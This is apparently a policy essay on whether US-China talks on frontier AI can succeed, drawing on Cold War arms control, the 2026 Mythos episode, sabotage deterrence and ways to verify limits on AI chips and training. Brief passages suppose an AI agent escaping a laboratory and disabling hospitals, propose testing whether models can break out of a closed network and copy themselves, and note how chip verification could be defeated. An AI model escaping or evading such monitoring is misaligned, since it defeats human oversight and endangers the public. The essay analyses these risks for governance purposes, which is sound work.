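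Stalin had also ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, so he might well have refused any plan that left the Soviet Union without one. There was no stalemate from his side because he could expect to catch up. Some American officials thought the Soviets would need up to twenty years, while many scientists expected four or five. If Truman had believed the scientists, he might have been more willing to make concessions early, though nobody can know whether Stalin would have responded.

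The episode also counts against the claim that being first brings a lasting advantage. Four years of nuclear monopoly didn't get the United States the settlement it wanted. The comparison with AI is loose because the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and an advanced AI system could be copied and deployed much faster than a bomb could be built.

### The strategic arms talks, 1964 to 1969

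American presidents asked for talks on long-range nuclear weapons for most of the 1960s, and for years the Soviet Union refused or delayed. In January 1964 Lyndon Johnson proposed exploring a verified freeze on the number and type of strategic bombers, missiles and missile defenses. Moscow rejected it as inspection without disarmament. The freeze would also have kept the Soviet Union behind the United States.

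Johnson tried again after the Soviet Union began to build missile defenses around Moscow. In early 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, agreed in principle to talks but named no date. Johnson and Kosygin met that June in Glassboro, New Jersey, where Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, explained that if Moscow defended itself against missiles, the United States would build more of them to get through. Kosygin objected angrily that defensive weapons save lives and that offensive ones were the problem, and he still would not set a date for talks.

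A year later the Soviet Union changed its position. Gromyko, by then foreign minister, announced on June 27, 1968 that his government was ready to discuss both offensive and defensive weapons. The two governments planned to announce on August 21 that Johnson would visit the Soviet Union. On the night of August 20, Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson called off the announcement. His successor, Richard Nixon, spent much of 1969 reviewing American policy, and the talks opened in Helsinki on November 17.

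The table gives estimates by the Institute for Strategic Studies in London of each side's land-based intercontinental missiles.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | State of the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 834 | 200 | Moscow rejects a freeze |
| 1967 | 1,054 | 460 | Kosygin will not set a date |
| 1968 | 1,054 | 800 | Moscow accepts talks |
| 1969 | 1,054 | 1,050 | Talks open |

Approaching parity fits this timing best, because by 1968 the Soviet Union could discuss a limit without accepting permanent inferiority. That made talks acceptable, but something else must have made them attractive. The United States still had about four times as many missiles on submarines in 1969, and Moscow might have done better by waiting longer, since the Americans had stopped adding land-based missiles while the Soviet Union was building hundreds a year.

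Missile defense is the most likely reason Soviet policy changed. Three months after Glassboro, McNamara announced that the United States would build a limited system of its own. An American defense threatened to cancel out the missiles that the Soviet Union had just paid for, which gave Kosygin's colleagues a reason to want a limit on defenses. On June 24, 1968, three days before Gromyko's announcement, the US Senate voted to keep funding the system. Three days was almost certainly too short for Soviet leaders to change their policy in response to the vote, but they had known about the program for nine months.

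Cost motivated both governments throughout the decade, so it is a poor explanation for a change in one year. Satellites made an agreement possible by letting each side count the other's missiles, but both countries had them by 1962, so they don't explain the date either.

In both 1946 and 1964, the leader made the first proposal, and the country that was behind refused terms that would have kept it behind. This history counts against the claim that the leader is the one who won't negotiate. Bessent claims that the United States can hold AI talks with China because it is ahead. That may explain why the United States is willing to talk, but it gives Beijing no reason to accept a limit.

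A lot depends on whether Beijing cares more about the American lead in computing power or in model capability. When Johnson proposed his freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union had about a quarter as many intercontinental missiles as the United States. China has perhaps a seventh to a ninth as much computing power as the United States, so a freeze on computing power would look even worse to Beijing than Johnson's freeze looked to Moscow. But Chinese models are only months behind, so a rule about what models may do, or how developers must test them, would apply to two countries that are nearly level.

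### Would threats of sabotage create a deadlock?

Two sides of unequal strength can be in a stalemate if the weaker one can stop the stronger one from winning. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the United States and China are already in this position. The paper, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, calls it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

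If China learned that an American company was about to build an AI system that could give the United States control over everyone else, Beijing would try to stop it. It could start by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt the training or damage the equipment, then attack the data center's power supply, and bomb the data center as a last resort. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. If both governments expect this, neither can win by racing ahead. A lead in chips hardly changes this, because a country with a ninth of the computing power can still attack a power station.

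For the threat of sabotage to deter anyone, each government has to know when the other is close to a breakthrough, be able to stop it, and be believed when it threatens to. Critics have doubted all three. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas an AI project can make rapid progress inside a building that looks the same from outside. Sabotage might also do no more than delay a project whose owner has copies of the model and other data centers. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND questioned in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) whether a government would risk a major war over a breakthrough that might never come.

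The Cairo Review foresees similar attacks but warns that they could lead to war. It argues that as either country nears human-level AI, uncertainty about the other's progress could prompt pre-emptive attacks on data centers or Chinese action against Taiwan, where a single company makes most of the advanced chips. MAIM's proponents would answer that governments can reduce this danger by agreeing beforehand on what would provoke an attack, building data centers away from cities, and letting each other see more of what happens inside them.

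These measures would need some negotiation, so MAIM may be more useful as an argument for talks than as an explanation of why talks should already be easy. Trump still talks about a race that somebody will win, and the official accounts of the 2026 talks mention no threat of sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang may be right about what Beijing would do in a crisis, but there is little sign that this prospect has changed anyone's plans in Washington.

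### Negotiating from ahead

Some people who want the United States to stay ahead also think it should use its lead to negotiate. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for extending the lead over China, partly to gain time to manage the risks and partly to increase American leverage in international negotiations. Anthropic has also urged policymakers to secure the lead before the opportunity passes, by tightening chip controls and acting against distillation. But there is always a case for extending the lead a little further before using it, and each new restriction gives Beijing another reason to distrust any later offer to negotiate.

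Parrack's case for slowing down early is stronger because it relies on the American lead in computing power, not on Chinese goodwill. Extra computing power speeds up research, but less than proportionally. A leading American laboratory with about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese competitor might do research about 1.9 times as fast, which implies that speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. If the United States gave up some of its lead in models to make them safer, it could still match the pace of Chinese research with a fraction of its chips.

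Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power and the United States has 9. If each puts half a unit into research, the United States has 8.5 left to run AI systems for its economy and armed forces, while China has 0.5, or one-seventeenth as much. This assumes that export controls keep working and that American companies coordinate about as well as Chinese ones do, and Parrack lists both assumptions as possible weaknesses. Beijing might dislike an equal limit on research because it would leave the American advantage in everything else intact.

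The arms talks support the case for an early deal. If Moscow had accepted Johnson's freeze in 1964, the United States would have kept a lead of about four to one in land-based missiles. The 1972 agreement allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 launchers for these missiles and the United States 1,054. The United States still had an advantage because it had learned to put several warheads on one missile, and the two sides could not agree on terms for banning the technique. The Soviet Union mastered it within a few years, and its bigger missiles could carry more warheads. Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences of multiple warheads more carefully. But the same history gives the country that is behind a reason to hold out, because the Soviet Union got much better terms by waiting eight years.

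The limits a leading country can accept also depend on how easily it can withdraw. A cap on the computing power used to train a model would bind American companies first, because they have the most computing power. Finke, who studies how such a cap might end, recommends a fixed initial term, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far. If a country outside the agreement started building one, the members would have about that long to respond before it caught up. These terms would make the cap easier for Washington to accept, but they would also make the American promise less valuable to Beijing.

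Governments have occasionally given up races that they could have won. At the Washington naval conference in November 1921, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened by offering to scrap thirty American capital ships, half of them still under construction. Britain, which had led the world at sea for more than a century, accepted equality with the United States. The Americans could probably have outbuilt everyone, but Congress did not want to pay for the ships. The treaty limited battleships until Japan withdrew in the 1930s. In the AI race, America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or about 2 percent of the country's economic output, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Most of that is private money, so Congress cannot stop this race by refusing to pay for it.

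## Harm: does a catastrophe have to come first?

A deadlock can last for decades if neither side minds it much. Cyprus has been divided since 1974, and leaders of the two sides have negotiated on and off without reaching a settlement. One common explanation is that the ceasefire line is quiet and life is tolerable on both sides. Ripeness therefore requires pain, or the threat of it, as well as a deadlock. This is a problem for frontier AI because the worst harms are still ahead, and governments might act only after the disaster that an agreement was supposed to prevent.

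Leaders may act in response to present harm, a near miss or only a forecast of harm. Two US-Soviet agreements in 1963 followed years of harm and one very near miss. The 1987 treaty on the ozone layer was based mostly on a forecast.

### The Cuban missile crisis and the agreements of 1963

Nuclear testing was harming people well before the Cuban missile crisis. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). In 1954 fallout from an American test reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and contributed to the death of one of its crew. In 1959 radioactive deposits turned up in wheat and milk in the northern United States (JFK Library, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). Protests against testing spread around the world.

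This pressure helped start negotiations but not finish them. The Soviet Union first proposed a test ban in 1955, as part of a disarmament plan that Washington was certain to refuse. In 1958 the three countries agreed to stop testing while they negotiated, and talks opened in Geneva on October 31. They argued mainly about inspections. By the spring of 1960 they were fairly close to a deal, but on May 1 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, which ended the chance of an agreement that month. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed. The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962 (Kimball and Boese 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*).

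In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev remove the missiles. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes how badly the two governments communicated while war seemed close. Some messages took many hours to arrive, and at one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what the Soviets wanted. Khrushchev agreed on October 28 to withdraw the missiles. The two leaders turned to disarmament in their letters that day, and Kennedy named a test ban as a priority, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

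The Cuban missile crisis had its clearest effect on the hotline, a direct line between the two leaders. The United States proposed it on December 12, 1962, the Soviet Union accepted on April 5, 1963, and the two governments signed the agreement on June 20. The idea was at least four years old. Both governments had included better communication between leaders in their disarmament proposals earlier in 1962, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists. But Moscow had offered it only as part of a much larger package. After the crisis it accepted the hotline by itself, probably because the crisis had exposed the communication problem that a hotline would fix, and the fix cost almost nothing.

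The crisis's effect on the test ban is harder to determine. On December 19 Khrushchev offered to allow two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted more, and the talks stalled again. Until late spring Khrushchev also refused a more limited treaty banning all but underground tests. The leaders kept exchanging secret messages, and in his *American University Commencement* speech on June 10, 1963, Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries held back too. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. On July 2 he accepted the limited ban. Negotiators met in Moscow on July 15 and finished in ten days. The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on August 5, and the US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

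People close to Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis had changed him. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, remembered him as more passionately devoted to arms control afterwards than any other president he had known (quoted by the Atomic Heritage Foundation). Burr and Montford also think the danger increased interest in a treaty on both sides. But the idea predated the crisis, since the United States had floated a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev took more than eight months after the crisis to accept one. Both governments also had other motives. Kennedy wanted to hold back China's nuclear program, Moscow worried about West Germany getting the bomb, and the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China.

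The Cuban missile crisis probably made the two leaders keener to finish an agreement that years of nuclear fallout and diplomacy had prepared. Without the earlier talks, they would have had much less to finish. The U-2 incident and the Berlin crisis had made agreement harder. Cuba may have been different because it left both leaders afraid of losing control of events as well as of each other.

The treaty also shows a risk in relying on present harm. Much of the public pressure for further limits ended when the fallout did, as Kimball and Boese point out. The superpowers tested underground for about three more decades, and Kennedy had won over his military chiefs partly by promising an aggressive program of underground tests. An AI agreement that dealt only with the most visible harm, such as criminal hacking, could likewise reduce the pressure for other limits.

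### Acting early on the ozone layer

In the mid-1970s, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Most of the damage, including extra skin cancers, would come decades later. The American diplomat Richard Benedick recalled that people ridiculed the theory before it was proven.

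In March 1985, 28 countries agreed in Vienna to share information about CFCs and to let the United Nations Environment Programme begin talks on controls. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required large cuts in CFCs. That October, Meadows (1987) celebrated it as a case of humanity preventing an environmental catastrophe for once, rather than trying to repair one afterwards.

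Governments could already see the ozone hole, so they were not acting purely on a forecast, although scientists had not yet settled its cause when the negotiators signed. But they acted without waiting for a wave of cancers, and the public was not especially frightened. Months after the signing, fewer than half of Americans expressed serious concern about ozone, according to Pielke in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*.

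Governments could act early largely because acting was cheap. Dialogue Earth recounts that DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, identified a substitute in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. The company still told Congress in 1987 that the science was inconclusive, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, but it had a product to sell if the rules changed. Negotiators also started from the Vienna agreement. They wrote terms that governments could tighten as the evidence improved, and IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* counts this flexibility among the treaty's strengths. Countries have since phased out more than 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

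Frontier AI is like CFCs in one helpful way, because a small number of companies make most of it. But a country that gave up CFCs could still have refrigerators, and nobody expected CFCs to decide a war. A country that stopped at today's AI models would have no substitute for the more advanced ones, which many of its leaders think will determine its power. A rule about safeguards is closer to the CFC case, because a company can sell nearly the same model with better protection against misuse.

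### Mythos and the return to talks

Anthropic introduced a model called Mythos in April 2026 and said it had found thousands of serious weaknesses in operating systems and other software. Banks and governments hurried to repair their systems before anyone could exploit the weaknesses. The episode demonstrated a danger before any catastrophe had occurred, which places it between a forecast and a near miss.

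Mythos seems to have affected diplomacy. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a Los Angeles Times report published in May, cites officials who said that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing. It also reports that Bessent was shaken by a meeting with the heads of America's largest banks and then recommended government reviews of future models. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese leaders had felt much less urgency than the Americans in 2024, but that their urgency had since increased. A source told Chen, reporting for Reuters, that China had suggested a dialogue led by Bessent and a Chinese vice finance minister, Liao Min.

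Most of this comes from American officials, who had reasons to present the talks as a response to danger. The summit was going to happen anyway, which gave both sides a convenient occasion to talk. Still, the talks contrast sharply with those in Geneva in 2024, where, according to people who were there, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical. One model apparently did more to change that attitude in a few weeks than argument had in two years.

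Both governments were alarmed, but for different reasons. American officials worried that hackers would obtain a model like Mythos and that Chinese companies would build their own. Chinese officials worried about the Americans who already had Mythos. Anthropic refused to give Beijing access, according to Semafor's *AI tensions loom over Trump-Xi meeting*. By August, officials in Beijing privately feared that Mythos could become an offensive weapon, according to Stan's *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). They were also drafting possible sanctions in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026).

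So the same event gave both governments a reason to talk, but it also gave China a reason to catch up. The research firm IDC China warned that being shut out of Mythos could leave the country a generation behind in AI defenses. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Reuters that it is very hard to find common ground when one side wants to contain a risk and the other sees the containment as an attack.

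### Cyberattacks and financial losses

By autumn AI was causing harm that governments could count. On November 24 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring, and Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says AI probably played a part in many of them. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

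China has the same problem, if Qing Yuan's account in Qiushi of attacks on its water and power systems is right. Criminals who attack both countries are probably the closest thing to a common enemy that the two governments will have. But each government can easily blame the other. The British agency found that attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so Washington can blame China for publishing them, while Beijing can blame the American companies that make the most capable models. Each government also suspects the other's state hackers.

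The attacks may also be too manageable to force a negotiation. The British agency said they were faster and cheaper than before but not a new kind of attack, and that ordinary good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. A minister who reads that will probably fund security before considering a treaty.

Financial exposure is even less likely to bring the two governments together, because most of it is American. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and the Bank of England warned in November that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). In May the Los Angeles Times put OpenAI's value at nearly $800 billion and that of leading listed Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion. A crash would hurt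 China through trade and its own markets, but much less directly. It might also make Washington more protective of its AI companies and less willing to accept limits on them. An attack that brought down banks in both countries would hurt both directly, and this danger seems to be the one that moved Bessent.

### Would a warning shot help?

People who work on AI risk use the term "warning shot" for an AI accident that is serious enough to change policy but mild enough for the world to recover. For example, an AI agent might escape from a laboratory and shut down several hospitals before anyone could stop it.

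The best precedent is Chernobyl. A Soviet reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, and that September governments adopted a binding convention that requires countries to give early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect others. The convention came quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published voluntary guidelines that negotiators could build on. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* uses Chernobyl and the Cuban missile crisis to argue that shocks drive the governance of new technologies more than years of abstract debate, and suggests that Mythos may be such a shock.

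A reader of the Geopolitechs article replied that comparing AI to the Cuban missile crisis was exaggerated. People feared nuclear war in 1962, the reader argued, because they had seen what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and no AI disaster has had a similar effect on the public. If that is right, a near miss with AI might not frighten anyone enough, because few people could picture the disaster they had avoided.

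A warning shot could also make things worse. Suppose an American company's AI agent disabled the payment systems of several Chinese banks. Beijing would have to decide whether this was an accident, a crime or an attack, and most of the evidence would be on the company's computers. Washington would say it was an accident, but it would say the same if it had ordered an attack. After Chernobyl, other countries had independent evidence. Moscow kept quiet at first, but Swedish instruments detected the radiation within two days, and there was no doubt where it came from. An AI accident might leave no such trace, so an embarrassed government could hide it.

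An alarming event can also speed up a race. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States put more money into missiles and science, even though the satellite had hurt nobody. A powerful AI system that went wrong could have a similar effect, because it would still have shown how powerful it was. Leaders also tend to treat a shock as part of a dispute they are already having. After a hacking incident linked to China, the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The administration was responding to a danger from China as well as a danger from AI.

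A warning shot would be most likely to open serious talks if it hurt both countries, if investigators could quickly show that it was an accident, and if officials had a proposal ready. Officials can prepare the proposal and, to some extent, the means of investigating, but they can't choose what kind of accident happens. Relying on a warning shot would therefore be unwise, even apart from the people it would harm.

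### Seeing the danger without the accident

Scientists have sometimes persuaded governments to act without a disaster. In August 1958, the day after Western and Soviet-bloc experts finished their joint report on detecting nuclear tests, Eisenhower announced that the United States was ready to suspend testing. The report addressed whether a ban could work, not how dangerous testing was. Still, the episode suggests that a finding carries more weight when scientists from both sides endorse it.

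Forecasts about AI have mostly come from one side, but they have had some influence. By September, concern about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the Washington summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). That month a leading safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at 10 percent, as reported in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). But there is no agreed method for producing such a number, so a government that doesn't want to believe it can easily dismiss it.

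The source of a warning matters as well. When Amodei published an essay that month calling for slower development, China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering" in response, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Amodei had also argued in the essay for keeping advanced chips away from China, so Beijing unsurprisingly read the warning as part of a strategy against it.

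Demonstrations look more promising, given what Mythos did. Laboratories in each country could agree on a test of whether, for example, a model can break out of a closed network and copy itself. They could then run the test on their own models and compare results without handing over any models. Each government would hear about the danger from its own scientists, whom it has more reason to believe than the other country's.

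Officials could also simulate an accident together. If they simulated the case of the Chinese banks, they would probably find out within an hour that they did not know whom to call or what evidence to ask for. There is little evidence that such exercises change the minds of heads of government, who rarely take part. Vivid fiction can have some effect on them. Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary in October 1983 that *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, had left him greatly depressed. But he signed his first major arms treaty with the Soviet Union four years later, after Moscow had a new leader, and the film can have been only a small part of the reason.

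A joint exercise would also meet with suspicion because, according to Sullivan, Beijing tends to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Chinese officials would probably trust the exercise more if they wrote half of the scenarios, including some in which the Americans are at fault.

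## A way out: could each side check that the other complies?

Fear of a disaster or an endless race gives leaders a reason to want an agreement. They also need to see a way out, which means believing that a solution is possible and that the other side is also looking for one and will reciprocate concessions.

A government can often see whether the other side has reciprocated a concession. If China cuts a tariff, American exporters notice at the border. But if both countries promised to stop training larger AI models, American officials would know that their own companies had stopped and could only hope that Chinese laboratories had. Beijing would have the same doubt about the Americans. Belief that a binding limit on AI is possible therefore depends largely on verification, much more than belief in a hotline would.

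### Why governments refuse inspectors

Governments often refuse to let inspectors in, even though inspection is the obvious way to check compliance. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes this to two requirements that sometimes no inspection can meet together. Monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned (the security requirement).

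A simplified version of their model, without discounting, has a country A that monitors and a country B that might cheat. Each year B can spend *k* on a secret project that succeeds with probability *λ*. If the project fails, A still detects it with probability *τ*. If it succeeds, everyone finds out. A rewards B for complying with *R*, a share of the total *S* that the two countries save by not racing. B loses this reward if A learns of the cheating. B complies if

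[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*R* ≥ *λG* − *k*,

where *G* is what B gains from a successful project. A keeps *S* − *R*, and stays in the deal only if this is at least *E*, the amount it could gain by exploiting what its inspectors saw.

Suppose the deal caps the training of AI models and A checks B's data centers. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a secret training run costs B 1 unit and has a 20 percent chance of success, which would be worth 35 units to B. B's expected gain from cheating is then 0.2 × 35 − 1, or 6 units. The deal saves the two countries 20 units in total.

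| Monitoring | Detection (*τ*) | Chance that B loses the reward | Reward B needs | Left for A | A's gain from exploiting it (*E*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images only | 10% | 28% | 21.4 | Nothing | 0 | B cheats |
| Inspectors count chips and read power meters | 50% | 60% | 10 | 10 | 4 | The deal holds |
| Inspectors read all code and copy models | 90% | 92% | 6.5 | 13.5 | 16 | A breaks the deal |

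If A can monitor B only by satellite, it can't offer a reward large enough to keep B compliant. Full access to B's code would give A so much information that A would rather use it than keep the deal. B can foresee this and will refuse the inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections exposed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. B could admit inspectors everywhere, and A would be no worse off militarily than without a deal. So distrust alone doesn't explain why arms control is rare. The obstacle is that inspectors would also see things other than cheating.

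Iraq is their starkest example. It had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, who wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office in charge of his personal security. The United States was trying to organize Saddam's overthrow at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

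Negotiators found a better solution for the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States had first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. It later proposed close monitoring of a single factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

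AI makes the problem worse because data centers resemble other buildings, AI chips have many civilian uses, and the most valuable secrets run on the same chips that inspectors would need to check. But private companies own most of the American sites, so inspectors there would see fewer military secrets. The model's assumption that success becomes public fits AI poorly. A government could keep an advanced AI system secret and use it for espionage, which makes cheating more tempting.

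### The argument over nuclear test inspections

In early 1958 the Soviet Union proposed that the nuclear powers stop testing, and at the end of March it stopped its own tests. Before deciding whether to follow, Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with Khrushchev to have scientists study whether anyone could police a ban. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21. Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania sent delegations, but Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, released by the CIA, describes the conference as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West.

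The scientists looked at detecting tests by sampling the air for radioactive debris and by recording sound waves, earth tremors and electromagnetic signals. According to Burr and Montford, they concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect tests in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The scientists did not settle who would staff the posts, or who would decide when inspectors should visit the site of a suspicious tremor.

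This was enough to open formal talks. In his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), Eisenhower called the finding all the more important because the Soviet experts agreed with it. Both governments now had reason to think that a solution existed and that the other side's scientists thought so too, which nearly meets the definition of a way out.

The talks then stalled on the questions the experts had left open. According to Time magazine, the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, first demanded an immediate, permanent halt to testing, with inspection to be discussed later. Moscow also wanted what amounted to a veto over inspections, and control posts staffed mainly by the host country. New American data suggested that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The data turned out to be misleading, but they strengthened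 American opponents of a ban, and conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on an airtight system.

The Soviet Union eventually dropped the veto, and the dispute narrowed to how many inspections to allow each year. The United States usually proposed 20, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union usually proposed three. A paper from the Eisenhower years, in an archive kept by the advocacy group ICAAD, rejected any quota based on "a purely political decision" and called for one based on science. In late 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew even its own quota, and Tsarapkin offered a four-paragraph treaty with no inspections at all. In 1962 the West was asking for at least twelve inspections a year and 180 control posts, 19 of them in the Soviet Union. By the end of that year Khrushchev would again accept two or three inspections. US officials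 thought eight to ten would deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six.

The two governments could probably have settled on four inspections if they had disagreed only about how to detect earthquakes, but Khrushchev also thought the inspectors would be spies. He later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He had some reason for suspicion, since Eisenhower had hoped that inspections would help open up Soviet society. Better science could not resolve the disagreement, because more inspections made the Americans feel safer and the Soviets less safe.

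The 1963 treaty avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests and banning only those that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. An AI agreement could likewise choose what to limit partly by what outsiders can see.

### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that known data centers are doing what their owners declare and that nobody has a large hidden one. The table lists the main methods, with development times from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors halting work on superintelligence.

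| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | Time to develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | Missing or smuggled chips | Where each country's chips are, which would help a saboteur | Under 1 year |
| Chips that report their location | Chips that have moved | Approximate location | 2–4 years |
| Inspectors and cameras in data centers | Added, removed or altered chips | Equipment, layout and anything else on the site | Under 1 year for counting chips |
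| Slow links between groups of chips | Equipment set up for a large training run | Very little, because inspectors need no code | Under 1 year |
| Re-running declared work | False accounts of what the chips did | Code, data and models, if the checking site leaks | 1–5 years |
| Monitoring devices in or beside chips | Forbidden uses, as they happen | Little by design, but everything if someone hides a backdoor | 2–5 years |
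| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects of any kind | Whatever the staff know | Under 1 year |

New chips are fairly easy to count, because very few factories make the most advanced ones. But counting them would require inspectors in China's factories as well as Taiwan's, since Huawei's output is growing. Existing chips are harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only 15 percent.

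A chip could also help verify its own location. Trusted servers would send it a message and time the reply, and a slow reply would suggest the chip was far away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests developing these checks for American export controls first, then using them for international agreements. This would test the technology, but Beijing might reject a tool Washington had built to keep chips out of China. The method also fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, because another computer could then answer in its place.

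Inside a data center, inspectors could compare the chips' serial numbers with the register and watch the gates for chips going in or out. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering users' questions takes at most a few hundred. An operator could therefore divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with only slow links between groups, and inspectors could check the cables to confirm this. Scher and Thiergart think this may be one of the best options if governments need verification soon. It would become less reliable if developers learned to train large models over slow connections, and they are making progress.

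An operator would keep a sealed record of each training run, including copies of the model saved at regular intervals. To check the declared work, inspectors would choose a short segment of the run, repeat it on other computers and compare the results. If the confirmed work accounted for nearly all of the chips' time, too little would be left for a forbidden run. The two governments would first need a computing site that both trusted not to leak, because the records would contain some of the most valuable secrets either country has.

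A monitoring device could avoid much of this exposure. In one design, a small secure processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with the box. The processor reports only whether the chip has been used to break the rules, much like the missile sensor in 1987. But each government would have to believe that the other had not hidden a backdoor in the device. China is already suspicious. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the company's H20 chips, and Nvidia denied that there were any.

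People may be the best source of evidence about research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that about half of the innovations behind two well-known models needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. No known method could find every group of computers that small. The paper lists 28 ways to check a ban on such research, including resident auditors and searches under an international warrant. Several have precedents. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff and visit any site at short notice, although no country has used its right to demand such a visit. An American program for reporting financial fraud has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010.

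Baker and colleagues say that whistleblower programs are ready to use but that their effectiveness is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A Chinese engineer would probably need asylum for their whole family before reporting anything, and Beijing would see an offer of asylum as an invitation to defect. As AI systems do more of the research, a secret project will also have fewer human witnesses.

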